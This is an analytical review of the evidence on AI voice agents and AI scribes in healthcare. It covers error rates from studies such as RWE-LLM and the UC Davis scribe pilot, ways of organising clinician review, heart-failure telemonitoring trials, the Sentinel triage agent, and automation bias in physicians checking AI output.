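*Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani et al., 2025) is the largest safety study of a voice agent, and it tested the same company's product. In the study, 6,234 American nurses and doctors made more than 307,000 test calls, speaking to the agent as a patient would and flagging anything that seemed wrong. Nurses at the company reviewed the flagged calls, and physicians decided the difficult cases.

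The share of calls with correct medical advice rose from about 80% for an early version to 99.38% for the latest. Advice that could cause minor harm fell to 0.07%. Advice that could cause severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10% between the first two numbered versions, then fell to zero. Adams and colleagues call the findings preliminary because the study is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

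Meenesh Bhimani, the lead author, is Hippocratic AI's co-founder and chief medical officer. In a company post with the same title, Bhimani (2025) writes that the method allows more than 95% of patient calls to run on "auto-pilot", so the company has an obvious interest in the result. The company has also published different figures for what appears to be the same study. Mukherjee and colleagues report 6,527 clinicians and a final accuracy of 99.58%. Elsewhere in the same paper, they give 93.23% for the first numbered version, compared with 96.79% in the preprint. These discrepancies don't change the general picture, but they make the second decimal place hard to trust.

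The study tested what the agent told the caller. In the scoring scale described in Hippocratic AI's *Built For Trust*, clinicians grade each response as correct, wrong but harmless, or wrong with a risk of minor, severe or fatal harm. The scale has no grade for a wrong number in a chart. Suppose a test caller says "one fifty" and the agent hears 115. An attentive caller would notice that something was wrong if the agent told her to carry on with her tablets and measure again next week, but she would have nothing to flag if it simply thanked her and asked the next question.

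The callers also differed from typical patients. A nurse playing a patient knows what systolic pressure is, probably states it clearly and in the expected order, and doesn't have to use a cuff or read a display. The study is reasonable evidence that the agent rarely gives dangerous advice to people who describe their problem well, but very weak evidence about whether a reading from an 80-year-old with a television on in the background would be recorded correctly in her chart.

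### Error rates from AI scribes

AI scribes have had more independent scrutiny. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) describes a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. The 31 participating physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They rated the harm each type of error could do if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

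| Type of error | Drafts affected | Drafts with a severity of 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the draft left out something the physician would have included | 64 (18.0%) | 7 (2.0%) |
| Hallucination: the draft contained something nobody had said | 41 (11.5%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| Accidental inclusion: the draft misused or misattributed something from the visit | 33 (9.3%) | 5 (1.4%) |
| Bias: the wording could lead to unfair treatment of some groups | 4 (1.1%) | 2 (0.6%) |

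About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors, and most errors were mild or moderate. For example, one draft recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, an error rated 2. But 19 drafts (5.3%) had at least one error rated 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes or a wrong instruction to continue the current dose of metformin, a diabetes drug. If the sample was typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts had an error that serious.

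The physicians rated drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day, relying on memory instead of a recording. They could recognise a hallucination fairly easily but would notice an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so there may have been more omissions than they reported. However, an omission was anything the physician would have put in their own note, so some of the 18% may reflect personal preference. The physicians were volunteers, and most assessed fewer than the 20 drafts requested.

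UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration. They gave recordings of five staged primary care visits to 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters, who didn't know who or what had written the notes, scored the human notes higher for every visit. In the worst case, a visit about back pain, the clinicians averaged 43.8 points out of 50 and the scribes 20.3, according to Federal Practitioner.

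Part of the score was for qualities such as organisation and brevity, so a difference of 23.5 points doesn't mean the scribes made twice as many errors. The clinicians also wrote their notes outside a working clinic, so they may have taken more care than they could between appointments. The researchers' contracts prevented them from reporting results for particular vendors, so hospitals can't use the study to choose between them.

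Federal Practitioner also mentions a 2025 study of five scribes, led by Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University. It found an average of 3.0 errors per case that could cause moderate to severe harm. At Davis, physicians recorded only 0.4 errors per draft, including trivial ones. The products and cases differed, and perhaps so did how thoroughly reviewers looked for errors. The estimates are too far apart for either to serve as a general error rate for AI scribes.

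In Canada, Ontario's Auditor General examined tests of 20 AI scribes that the province had approved for doctors to buy. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), 12 of the 20 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine added false information, including referrals and blood tests that nobody had mentioned, and 17 missed important details about the patients' mental health.

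These figures count products, so they are not error rates per note. *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that the tests used only two simulated conversations. If one of them contained a drug name that was hard to make out, it could have caused the drug errors in all 12 products. The categories are also unclear. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that 30% of the vendors had omissions or incomplete documentation, which would be six, yet 17 missed mental health details.

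The minister responsible for procurement replied that the errors arose in testing, not during appointments, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. This is a weak defence, since the province approved the products anyway. The C.D. Howe Institute defends them better by pointing out that the technology changes quickly and the findings apply only to tools in use up to summer 2025.

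In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run*, a group of Ontario doctors who use scribes argue that the audit's most important finding was how much the province's purchasing agency relied on unverified information from vendors, and that the press focused on the wrong part. Health systems that buy voice agents are in much the same position, because the best published error rates come from a company that sells the agents.

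### Which of these findings apply to voice agents?

The scribes' error rates don't apply to voice agents. A scribe has to turn a long conversation into a page of prose and decide what matters, which gives it many chances to leave something out or add something. A scribe that only listens also can't ask the doctor which dose she meant. A voice agent that collects a blood pressure needs two numbers and a date, and it can ask the patient to repeat them. An agent's entry is therefore probably less likely to contain an error than a scribe's note, and the rates from Mukherjee and colleagues are consistent with this.

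Voice agents can make several of the same kinds of error as AI scribes. The scribe at Davis recorded a spouse's medication as the patient's own, and a voice agent makes the same sort of mistake if it files a husband's blood pressure in his wife's chart. Noise is a problem for both, since many patients answer the phone in noisy rooms. In Reddy's study, the gap between scribes and clinicians was especially wide for visits with background noise or masks, though few patients wear masks on the phone.

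Omissions are likely to be a problem whenever an agent writes a summary of the call as well as recording the numbers. Maxim Topaz, who studies AI and nursing at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that AI scribes tend to fill gaps with plausible language, so a note with something missing still reads well. He also said that a scribe can document only what someone says aloud. A doctor in the room may see that a patient is short of breath and add it to the note. On a phone call, nobody sees the patient, so the chart will contain nothing about her breathing unless she mentions it or the agent asks.

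Taylor and colleagues' method would not work well for voice agents, since the nurse assessing the entries would not have been on the call. Checking the entries against the transcripts would understate the error rate, because it would leave out misheard numbers.

Photographs would give a better estimate. A clinic could ask a random sample of patients to send a picture of the monitor straight after the call, and staff could compare it with the chart. If 300 pictures in a row matched, the clinic could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 1%, and 3,000 matches would lower that limit to 0.1%. Patients who agreed to send a picture might be more careful than the rest, but even a few hundred pictures would be better evidence of the accuracy of a blood pressure agent's entries than anything now in print.

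## How do clinicians review the incoming data?

A wrong entry does less harm if a clinician spots it before anyone acts on it. Her chance of doing so depends partly on which entries the clinic asks her to review, how soon she sees them and what she can check them against.

### Four ways to organise review

In review before filing, a clinician approves each entry before it becomes part of the chart. In review after filing, the agent writes the entry first and a clinician checks it later. In exception review, clinicians see only the entries that a rule or an AI system has flagged. In a sampled audit, reviewers recheck a random share of calls, mainly to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. The timings below are rough because each clinic sets its own.

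| Arrangement | Who looks, and at what | How soon | What the reviewer can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before filing | A nurse or doctor, at every entry | Hours or days after the call, depending on the queue | What the cuff displayed, and often anything the agent left out of its summary |
| Review after filing | A nurse or doctor, at entries already in the chart | Days or weeks after the call | The same, and often whether a colleague has already relied on the entry |
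| Exception review | The clinician on duty, at flagged entries | Minutes to a day after the flag | Everything the software didn't flag |
| Sampled audit | A quality reviewer, at the recording or transcript of a few calls | Often weeks after the call | What the cuff displayed, and every call outside the sample |

Reviewing data before filing it protects the chart best, but it is slow. If a reading of 182 arrives on Friday evening and waits for a nurse until Monday, a doctor who opens the chart on Saturday won't see it, so the clinic needs a separate escalation route for dangerous readings. The nurse also has little basis for checking a reading if she sees only "115/82" and an "approve" button. She may discover from the recording that the patient said "one fifty", but listening to the full call can use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

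At Emory, clinicians reviewed readings after they were filed but before the team submitted them for the quality measure. That deadline protects the score more than the patient, because a doctor could change the patient's medication based on a reading before anyone has checked it. *Trust and Uncertainty in the Implementation of a Pilot Remote Blood Pressure* describes a Singapore clinic where review was more closely tied to treatment. Patients uploaded readings at least once a week, and nurses checked them periodically and phoned anyone whose pressure was unexpectedly high. The nurses could then adjust the medication over the phone after consulting a doctor.

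Exception review can be as simple as checking readings against a fixed limit. *Home Blood Pressure Telemonitoring and Hypertension Management in Kenya* describes a programme in which an app sends each reading to a web page for clinicians, where software applies preset rules and raises alerts. The alerts appear only there, so a high reading leads to action only if somebody opens the page.

A sampled audit does little to protect any particular patient. Hippocratic AI's reviewers recheck 2.5% of calls, so a given wrong entry has a one in forty chance of being reviewed. But in an audit, reviewers also check calls that raised no alarm, which they never do in exception review.

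### How much work is it?

NYU Langone Health, in New York, runs one of the largest remote monitoring programmes in the United States. *Integrating Generative AI into Remote Patient Monitoring* (Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that its blood pressure service supports about 4,500 patients a month and collected more than 100,000 home readings in 2024. If the number of patients was steady, that is fewer than two readings per patient per month. If all 4,500 followed the American Heart Association's schedule of up to 28 readings in a week, they would send up to 126,000 readings that week.

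Clinicians can rate a home reading quickly when the patient's history is already on the screen. In *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians working this way took a median of 7 to 28 seconds per reading. At that speed, 100,000 readings would take about 190 to 780 hours, less than half a year of full-time work for one person. Most of the work is finding out what a reading means, for example by looking up the patient's medications and recent visits, and then contacting the patient.

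Alerts that leave out this context waste clinicians' time. *Clinician Decisions After Notification of Elevated Blood Pressure Measurements* (Lee, Anastos-Wallen and colleagues, 2022) followed 552 alerts about persistently high home readings from 162 patients. Clinicians acted on 343 of them. The other 209 (38%) led to no change in care, often because the alert did not account for office readings or an appointment already scheduled.

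NYU Langone has built a tool called AI Brain to help clinicians review incoming data. A chatbot encourages patients to send readings and helps them with their devices, and a part for clinicians summarises trends, writes text for the chart and drafts messages. Rodriguez and colleagues say that the tool reduced the burden of manual review, but their evidence is early observations and a survey, reported in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

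A clinician who reviews only a summary may also miss errors in individual readings. Suppose a patient's cuff shows 150 twice in a month, but one of the readings reaches the chart as 115. The charted average is then 132.5, which is below the limit of 140, and a clinician who sees only that average won't know that the two values were 35 points apart. With 28 readings, the same error would lower the average by only 1.25 points. Misheard numbers are a greater concern for a clinic that summarises spoken readings than for NYU Langone, whose chart system can receive readings directly from connected cuffs, as *Operational Implementation of Remote Patient Monitoring Within a Large Ambulatory Health System* explains.

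### Exception review of voice calls

A Spanish hospital has tried exception review with a voice agent. In *LOLATAO*, Santamaría, Antón-Maldonado and colleagues (2025) studied 49 patients who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, and were taking anticoagulants, which prevent clots. The agent phoned them every month and asked about things such as missed doses, bleeding and planned operations. The hospital's haematologists decided beforehand which answers should raise an alert. When one did, a doctor read the answer and the patient's history, then decided whether to intervene.

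About 37% of calls raised an alert, so the doctors could ignore the rest. They intervened after 55 of the 296 alerts (19%), or fewer than one intervention for every ten of the 579 calls. The number of alerts stayed about the same over the year, but interventions became rarer. The patients may have needed less help, or the doctors may have begun to discount the alerts.

The reported saving of 110 hours a year is doubtful. Santamaría and colleagues calculated it from the number of calls and the time a doctor would have needed for each. The calls averaged 3 minutes 17 seconds, or about 32 hours in total. Even with their assumptions that a doctor would be 20% slower and need two minutes to prepare for each call, the saving would be closer to 60 hours, before subtracting the time spent on 296 alerts.

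It is also unclear how many problems the agent missed. The team compared the alerts with medical records and with what patients told them, but they don't describe checking the calls without an alert in the same way. If a patient mentioned bleeding and the agent misunderstood her, her call would count as one that needed no review.

### Does faster review save lives?

Researchers have run many trials of remote monitoring in heart failure, where the heart pumps too weakly and fluid builds up. The main trials tested whether patients do better when clinicians regularly receive home readings. They predate language-model voice agents, so they provide only indirect evidence about these agents.

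The trial most like a voice agent programme is Tele-HF, reported by Chaudhry, Mattera and colleagues (2010) in *Telemonitoring in Patients with Heart Failure*. They randomly assigned 1,653 recently hospitalised patients to usual care or to daily calls to an automated line, where they answered questions with the telephone keypad. Steventon and colleagues later found many rounded weights in the data from these calls. Certain answers raised a flag. Coordinators at 33 cardiology practices reviewed the answers every weekday except holidays and had to contact each flagged patient and document what they did. Staff at Yale checked every two to three weeks that they had done so. After 180 days, 52.3% of the monitored patients had died or been readmitted to hospital, compared with 51.5% of those receiving usual care.

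BEAT-HF added more human contact. Its 1,437 patients received either usual care or a programme that combined teaching about heart failure from nurses, coaching by telephone, and devices that sent their weight, blood pressure, heart rate and symptoms every day. According to *Remote Monitoring in Chronic Heart Failure Patients*, the odds of death were 14% lower with monitoring, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 36% lower to 16% higher. Monitoring did not reduce hospital admissions.

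TIM-HF2, a German trial, had a better result. *Efficacy of telemedical interventional management in patients with heart failure (TIM-HF2)* (Koehler, Koehler and colleagues, 2018) analysed 1,538 patients, half of whom sent daily measurements to a centre in Berlin staffed day and night by doctors and nurses. The staff could change patients' drugs, send a doctor to their homes or admit them to hospital. Over about a year, 61 of the 765 monitored patients died, compared with 89 of the 773 in usual care, a 30% lower rate. Monitored patients also lost 17.8 days a year to death or unplanned cardiovascular admissions, compared with 24.2 in usual care.

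Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how the clinics organised review. They say alerts overwhelmed the staff in the earlier trials, whereas TIM-HF2 had enough doctors to respond at any hour. This explanation is plausible, but the trials don't support it very well.

Tele-HF does not appear to have overwhelmed the average practice with data. It produced 29,163 flags, about 35 per monitored patient over six months, or 880 per practice. The trial enrolled patients from 2006 to 2009, and even if the average practice took part for only two years, it had fewer than two flags per working day. Some practices enrolled far more patients than others and may have struggled. Coordinators had to record a response to every flag, although one raised on a Friday night could wait until Monday. It is therefore hard to attribute the overall result to nobody reading the data.

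The original TIM-HF trial, which ran from 2008 to 2010, is a more serious problem. It also had heart failure specialists and nurses on duty around the clock, but it had no significant effect on deaths, according to *Telemonitoring for Chronic Heart Failure*, a review of the German programme. Having doctors on duty at night is therefore not enough by itself to reduce deaths.

TIM-HF2 also differed from the earlier trial in how it chose and monitored patients. Koehler and colleagues used the first trial's results to select patients who seemed likely to benefit, namely those hospitalized for heart failure within the past year who did not have major depression. They sorted patients into high and low risk with a blood test every three months, and software helped staff attend to the high-risk patients first. Nurses also interviewed every patient by phone each month.

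Patients in TIM-HF2 also sent data much more reliably. Of those assigned to monitoring, 97% sent measurements on at least 70% of the expected days, and the centre contacted patients within 24 hours of a missed transmission. In Tele-HF, among patients who had used the line at all, the share making at least three calls a week fell from 90% to 55%, and adherence in BEAT-HF was about 52%. The trials define adherence differently, but the gap is large. A later analysis of 538 BEAT-HF patients, *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, found that when patients weighed themselves more often in one week, they were less likely to die or enter hospital in the next. That may be partly because patients stop weighing themselves when they start to feel ill.

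The reduction in deaths is uncertain. The main analysis gave a p-value of 0.028, but a second analysis using a common cut-off of 393 days gave 0.063, above the usual threshold of 0.05. *Non-Invasive Telemonitoring in Heart Failure*, a review of 32 trials with 13,294 patients, found inconsistent effects on deaths. A proper test of the explanation would need to give some monitored patients fast review and others slow review, which none of the four trials above did.

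Koehler and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to changes in medication, such as adjusting the dose of diuretics, which remove fluid. If they are right, quick review helps because someone who is allowed to change the treatment sees the reading in time. A voice agent that collects readings for a clinic with no such person on duty would resemble Tele-HF more than TIM-HF2, even if its speech recognition were excellent. A centre like Berlin's must also be staffed, and NIHR's *telemedicine programme can prolong life for heart failure patients*, a British commentary on the trial, says the cost is likely to be high. It adds that the trial gave too little detail about usual care to predict the benefit in the UK.

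### Sentinel, an AI that decides what is urgent

Kim and colleagues think AI could provide this kind of attention more cheaply. They work for AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors patients with chronic diseases, and built a language-model agent called Sentinel. It rates each incoming reading as an emergency (contact the patient within an hour), urgent (within a day), something to monitor (review within two weeks) or not an issue. For each rating, Sentinel chooses which of the patient's diagnoses, drugs, earlier readings and recent call notes to look up.

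The study tested Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Three reviewers from a group of three physicians and three nurse practitioners rated each reading, and the majority's rating served as the correct answer. The study left out 33 readings on which all three reviewers disagreed. Of the remaining 467, the majority rated 24 as emergencies, and Sentinel caught 23. It rated 22.5% of the readings as more urgent than the majority did (overtriage) and 8.1% as less urgent (undertriage).

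A clinic mainly needs to know which readings reach a person within a day. Kim and colleagues compared Sentinel on this measure with fixed limits and with an adaptive rule that detects departures from the patient's own recent average.

| | Sentinel | Fixed limits | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught, of 104 urgent or emergency readings | 92 (88.5%) | 102 (98.1%) | 19 (18.3%) |
| Flagged unnecessarily, of 363 other readings | 52 (14.3%) | 148 (40.8%) | 22 (6.1%) |

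Sentinel's specificity, the share of the other readings that it correctly left unflagged, was therefore 85.7%. It produced 96 fewer unnecessary flags than the fixed limits, but missed 12 important readings, while the fixed limits missed 2. Whether the reduction in flags justifies the additional missed readings depends on what happens to the 12 patients, and the study didn't follow them up. The adaptive rule did badly because it treated consistently high pressure as normal.

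Context clearly helped in some cases. Most reviewers rated one 87-year-old woman's weight of 72.05 kilograms as not an issue. Sentinel rated it as urgent because she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 11 pounds in about two days, a likely sign of fluid retention. Two physicians who re-examined the case rated it at least as urgent.

Kim and colleagues report that individual clinicians caught only 60.0% of emergencies, compared with 97.5% for Sentinel. They judged each clinician by whether she gave the same rating as the other two reviewers on readings where those two agreed. This is fair in that her own vote doesn't help define the right answer, but it probably makes individual clinicians look worse than they are.

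The published totals imply that all three reviewers agreed on 8 of the 24 emergencies and split two to one on the other 16. The method scores each clinician against the other two and drops the reading if those two disagree. Each unanimous case therefore gives three hits. Each split case gives one miss, for the clinician who disagreed, and no score for the other two. That makes 24 hits and 16 misses, or 60%. Counting every vote on the 24 emergencies gives 56 out of 72, or 78%, but this overstates the clinicians' performance because their own votes helped decide what counted as an emergency. The true figure is probably between the two and still below Sentinel's. One nurse practitioner accounts for 7 of the 16 misses.

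Sentinel caught more emergencies partly because it rated more readings as emergencies. The majority of clinicians agreed with 23 of its 56 emergency ratings. Two physicians then re-examined the 17 readings that Sentinel had overrated most and, after discussion, did not uphold the majority's rating for any of them. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning while deciding, which may have swayed them (automation bias). The study also doesn't describe a similar re-examination of the 38 underrated readings.

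There were only 24 emergencies, so the 95% confidence interval for Sentinel's success rate runs from about 80% to 99%. AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and the six clinicians are among its authors. They worked from prepared summaries of old cases and couldn't phone anyone, so their ratings may not match what they would do on a ward or in a clinic. Any two of them gave the same rating only 59.7% of the time. The study is decent evidence that a language model can sort readings about as sensibly as a clinician working quickly from a summary, but it doesn't show that patients would be better off.

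### When one AI collects the reading and another decides who sees it

Kim and colleagues suggest connecting an agent like Sentinel to voice agents that phone patients, but say the combination would need separate validation. Their study used readings from home devices, so it didn't test how Sentinel would handle a misheard number.

A nurse who phones a patient for a blood pressure reading both collects the number and judges it, so the nurse can take breathlessness into account even when the reading is fine. When a voice agent collects the reading and a second AI system judges it, the second system receives only the number and the voice agent's notes. If the voice agent records 115 instead of 150 and omits the patient's dizziness, the second system may reasonably conclude that no one needs to review the reading. Comparing it with the patient's earlier readings may not help if the same voice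 agent collected those too, because they may contain errors as well.

Suppose 1,000 patients have readings that need attention within a day, and the voice agent mishears 1% of those readings and records them as normal. If an agent like Sentinel then catches 88.5% of the remaining 990 patients, it flags 876 and misses 114. Sorting errors would therefore cause far more missed patients than misheard readings would. A better model or a lower threshold could recover many of the 114. The other 10 have ordinary-looking numbers in their charts, so the sorting agent could find them only if something else seemed wrong.

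A clinic also has less control over which readings a clinician sees with Sentinel. The Spanish haematologists could read the list of answers that would trigger an alert before the first call. Sentinel has written guidelines, but when Kim and colleagues ran it five times on each of 100 readings, it rated only 83 the same way every time. The same reading can therefore reach a clinician on one run and not on another.

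Sentinel could still help catch the voice agent's mistakes, because it can compare a new reading with the old ones. Kim and colleagues found that it sometimes escalated a normal reading, such as 121 over 75, because the patient's earlier pressures had swung widely. They consider this a fault they can fix by tuning the system, and they may be right for readings sent straight from a cuff. But if a patient whose pressure is usually around 160 gives a reading by phone and the voice agent records 121, the drop may be the only sign in the chart that the agent misheard her.

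## Does clinician review catch the errors?

A clinician who opens a wrong entry still has to notice that it is wrong. Nobody seems to have measured how often clinicians notice errors in a voice agent's entries. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from physicians who checked AI-drafted messages, diagnostic suggestions and visit notes.

### Physicians missed two-thirds of planted errors

More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with the messages patients send through online portals, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues tested how well physicians check AI-drafted replies. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area reviewed replies to 18 fictitious messages and edited them before "sending" them.

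Four of the drafts contained errors. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Twenty physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to address it properly, according to Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts and that only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 75% of the participants called the drafts safe to use.

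Seven to nine physicians (35% to 45%) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four per draft must have edited it without correcting the error. An edit therefore shows that a physician read the draft, but not that they checked the part containing the error.

The study was small, and its result depends on four particular errors. Physicians may also take less care over an invented patient than a real one, or more care when researchers will see their work. In live pilots they have been warier of AI drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they used before sending them. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show how many errors they caught in the drafts they used.

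A draft can also influence a reply that the clinician does edit. Harvard AIM's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* describes a simulation with 100 invented cancer patients, in which the replies clinicians wrote on their own differed significantly in content from GPT-4's drafts and from the replies they wrote with a draft's help. If sent unedited, 7.7% of the drafts would have been unsafe. The model's mistakes tended to be about how urgent a problem was, which a nurse also needs to know after a monitoring call.

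### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers first described it in aviation and have since found it in several areas of medicine. In a study cited in *Black Box Warning*, a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment.

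Experience reduces the bias but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

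Training in AI doesn't remove automation bias either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial among physicians in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gives the results. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Half received sound suggestions for every case, while the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six.

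The physicians offered sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those offered some faulty ones scored 73.3%. The second group had faulty suggestions in only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the second group scored about 62% on the cases with faulty suggestions. Only about 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

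The trial had no group without AI, so the gap shows only how much worse physicians did with wrong advice than with right advice. It doesn't show that they would have done better alone. They were also making a diagnosis, which is harder than approving a blood pressure reading.

However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* concludes that physicians did not simply adopt content from a chatbot called PreA. The study compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used PreA with notes from ordinary consultations, and a classifier could hardly tell them apart. But the test looked for systematic differences between groups of notes, so it would probably miss a handful of copied errors. The physicians also saw the patients themselves, so they had their own information to compare with the chatbot's.

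### Few edits can mean good drafts or poor checking

Hospitals can't plant errors in every draft, so some measure how much clinicians edit. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports the best-known figures, which come from the scribe pilot at the University of California, Davis. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words in a note and left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) unchanged. The scribe's vendor calculated these figures and, because of technical problems, could supply them for only 960 of the pilot's 7,545 notes.

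A note left unedited may have had no errors. When the Davis physicians rated a sample of drafts, about two-thirds had no errors, far more than the share they left unedited, so all 143 unedited notes may have been fine. But if physicians left notes unedited regardless of quality, about 46 of the 143 would have had at least one error, and seven or eight would have had a serious one. The study didn't match edits to errors, so the number of unedited notes with errors could be anywhere from zero to 46.

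Physicians' habits also account for a lot of the editing. Individual physicians changed an average of 1.9% to 69.3% of the words. The median was 34.4% for ear, nose and throat specialists and 8.3% in family practice. The amount of editing doesn't show how many errors were corrected, because a physician who dislikes the scribe's style can rewrite half a page without correcting a fact, and changing "continue metformin" to "stop metformin" takes one word.

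Changes over time in the same clinic are more useful. The Davis team proposes tracking the shares of notes that physicians edit heavily or not at all, as an early sign that they are becoming less vigilant. A sudden fall in edits after a software update might mean that the drafts improved, while a slow fall with no change in the software seems more likely to mean that physicians are paying less attention.

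### Rare errors and missing information

Careful checking gets harder to sustain as the software improves. Biro and colleagues suggest that their physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were fine, even though four of the 18 were faulty. A nurse reviewing a good voice agent's entries would see far fewer errors. If she reviews 100 entries a day and 0.5% are wrong, she encounters one error every two days on average. If she catches a third of them, she makes one correction every six working days. After a month, she would have good reason to think checking was a waste of time.

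*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expecting few errors affects AI reviewers. The models checked financial briefs by looking up numbers in company accounts, and 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told the reviewer that only 3% were faulty, it made about seven fewer lookups. This isn't direct evidence about nurses, but anyone with limited time has the same reason to check less when they expect few errors.

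*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) points out that physicians in the portal simulation caught omissions at roughly the same rate as factual errors. Omissions ought to be harder to catch, because a physician can read and question a false statement that a patient has diabetes, but nothing on the screen shows that the note left out her dizziness. The test included only four errors, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. Physicians may also be so poor at catching false statements that they can't do much worse with omissions.

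AI reviewers are much better at detecting added or altered information than omissions. Fox and colleagues gave several AI reviewer designs a consultation transcript and pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single error, and tested whether they could tell the notes apart. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when something had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something had been removed. A clinic that uses a second AI system to check its voice agent's summaries should expect little help finding missing symptoms.

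The software performed better when it first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive version detected only 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of sound notes. The paper is a preprint, and its lead author works for the company Composo.

A voice agent can use the same idea more simply, because the clinic decides in advance what the agent should ask. If the entry has a required field for dizziness, a nurse can see when it is blank. Required fields don't help when a patient volunteers something that has no field.

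### Reviewing a call that nobody heard

The physicians in the portal simulation had the patient's message to compare with the draft. They could have found the blood clot and the ketoacidosis by reading the message and applying what they knew, but most didn't. The Davis physicians could remember the visit. A nurse who reviews a voice agent's entry wasn't on the call, and she can compare the entry with the patient's own words only if she opens the recording or transcript.

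People also tend to defer more to an AI system when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. If so, nurses would be most inclined to trust a voice agent's entries when they can't check them.

Reviewers can spot some errors without going back to the call. A systolic pressure of 15 can't be right, and neither can a diastolic pressure above the systolic one. Fox and colleagues mention a clearer example, an audit in which two of three AI scribes recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Any reviewer who knows the consultation was by telephone can reject such an entry. A blood pressure entry is also much shorter than a visit note, so a nurse can check every part of it properly.

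Clinicians are therefore likely to catch some types of error much more often than others. They may well catch more than the one-third caught in the portal simulation when entries are impossible or contradictory. They probably catch almost no falsely normal readings recorded without symptoms, unless the nurse listens to the recording or asks the patient again.

### How many errors remain after review?

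The number of wrong entries left after review is

N × e × (1 − d)

where N is the number of entries, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong entries that reviewers catch and correct. Suppose a clinic files 10,000 entries, 2% are wrong, and reviewers catch 30% of the errors. These figures are invented, although 30% is close to the result of the portal simulation. There are 200 wrong entries, the reviewers correct 60, and 140 remain.

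That calculation assumes a clinician looks at every entry. Suppose instead that the clinic uses exception review, half of the 200 errors are falsely normal, and the software flags all the others. The reviewers never see the 100 falsely normal errors and catch 30% of the other 100, which leaves 170 uncaught.

| Arrangement, with 10,000 entries | Errors caught | Errors left | Falsely normal readings left |
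|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry reviewed, 30% of errors caught | 60 | 140 | 70 |
| Exception review, 30% of flagged errors caught | 30 | 170 | 100 |
| Exception review, all flagged errors caught | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Every entry reviewed, 30% caught, but only 1% of entries wrong | 30 | 70 | 35 |

The third row is fairly realistic, because a repeat measurement usually exposes a false alarm. But even perfect review of flagged entries would leave the total at 100 or more. The first two rows also assume, optimistically, that reviewers catch the falsely normal readings they see as often as they catch other errors.

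Halving the error rate leaves 70 errors uncaught. To match that through better review alone, the clinic would have to catch 65% of errors instead of 30%, and 65% is about twice what physicians caught in the portal simulation. Having the voice agent ask the patient to confirm the number digit by digit is probably easier.

For prose notes, e depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (2026), the audit of scribes that Fox and colleagues mention, found a verified failure in between 28% and 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard applied. An error is easier to define for a blood pressure, because the number in the chart either matches the cuff reading or doesn't.

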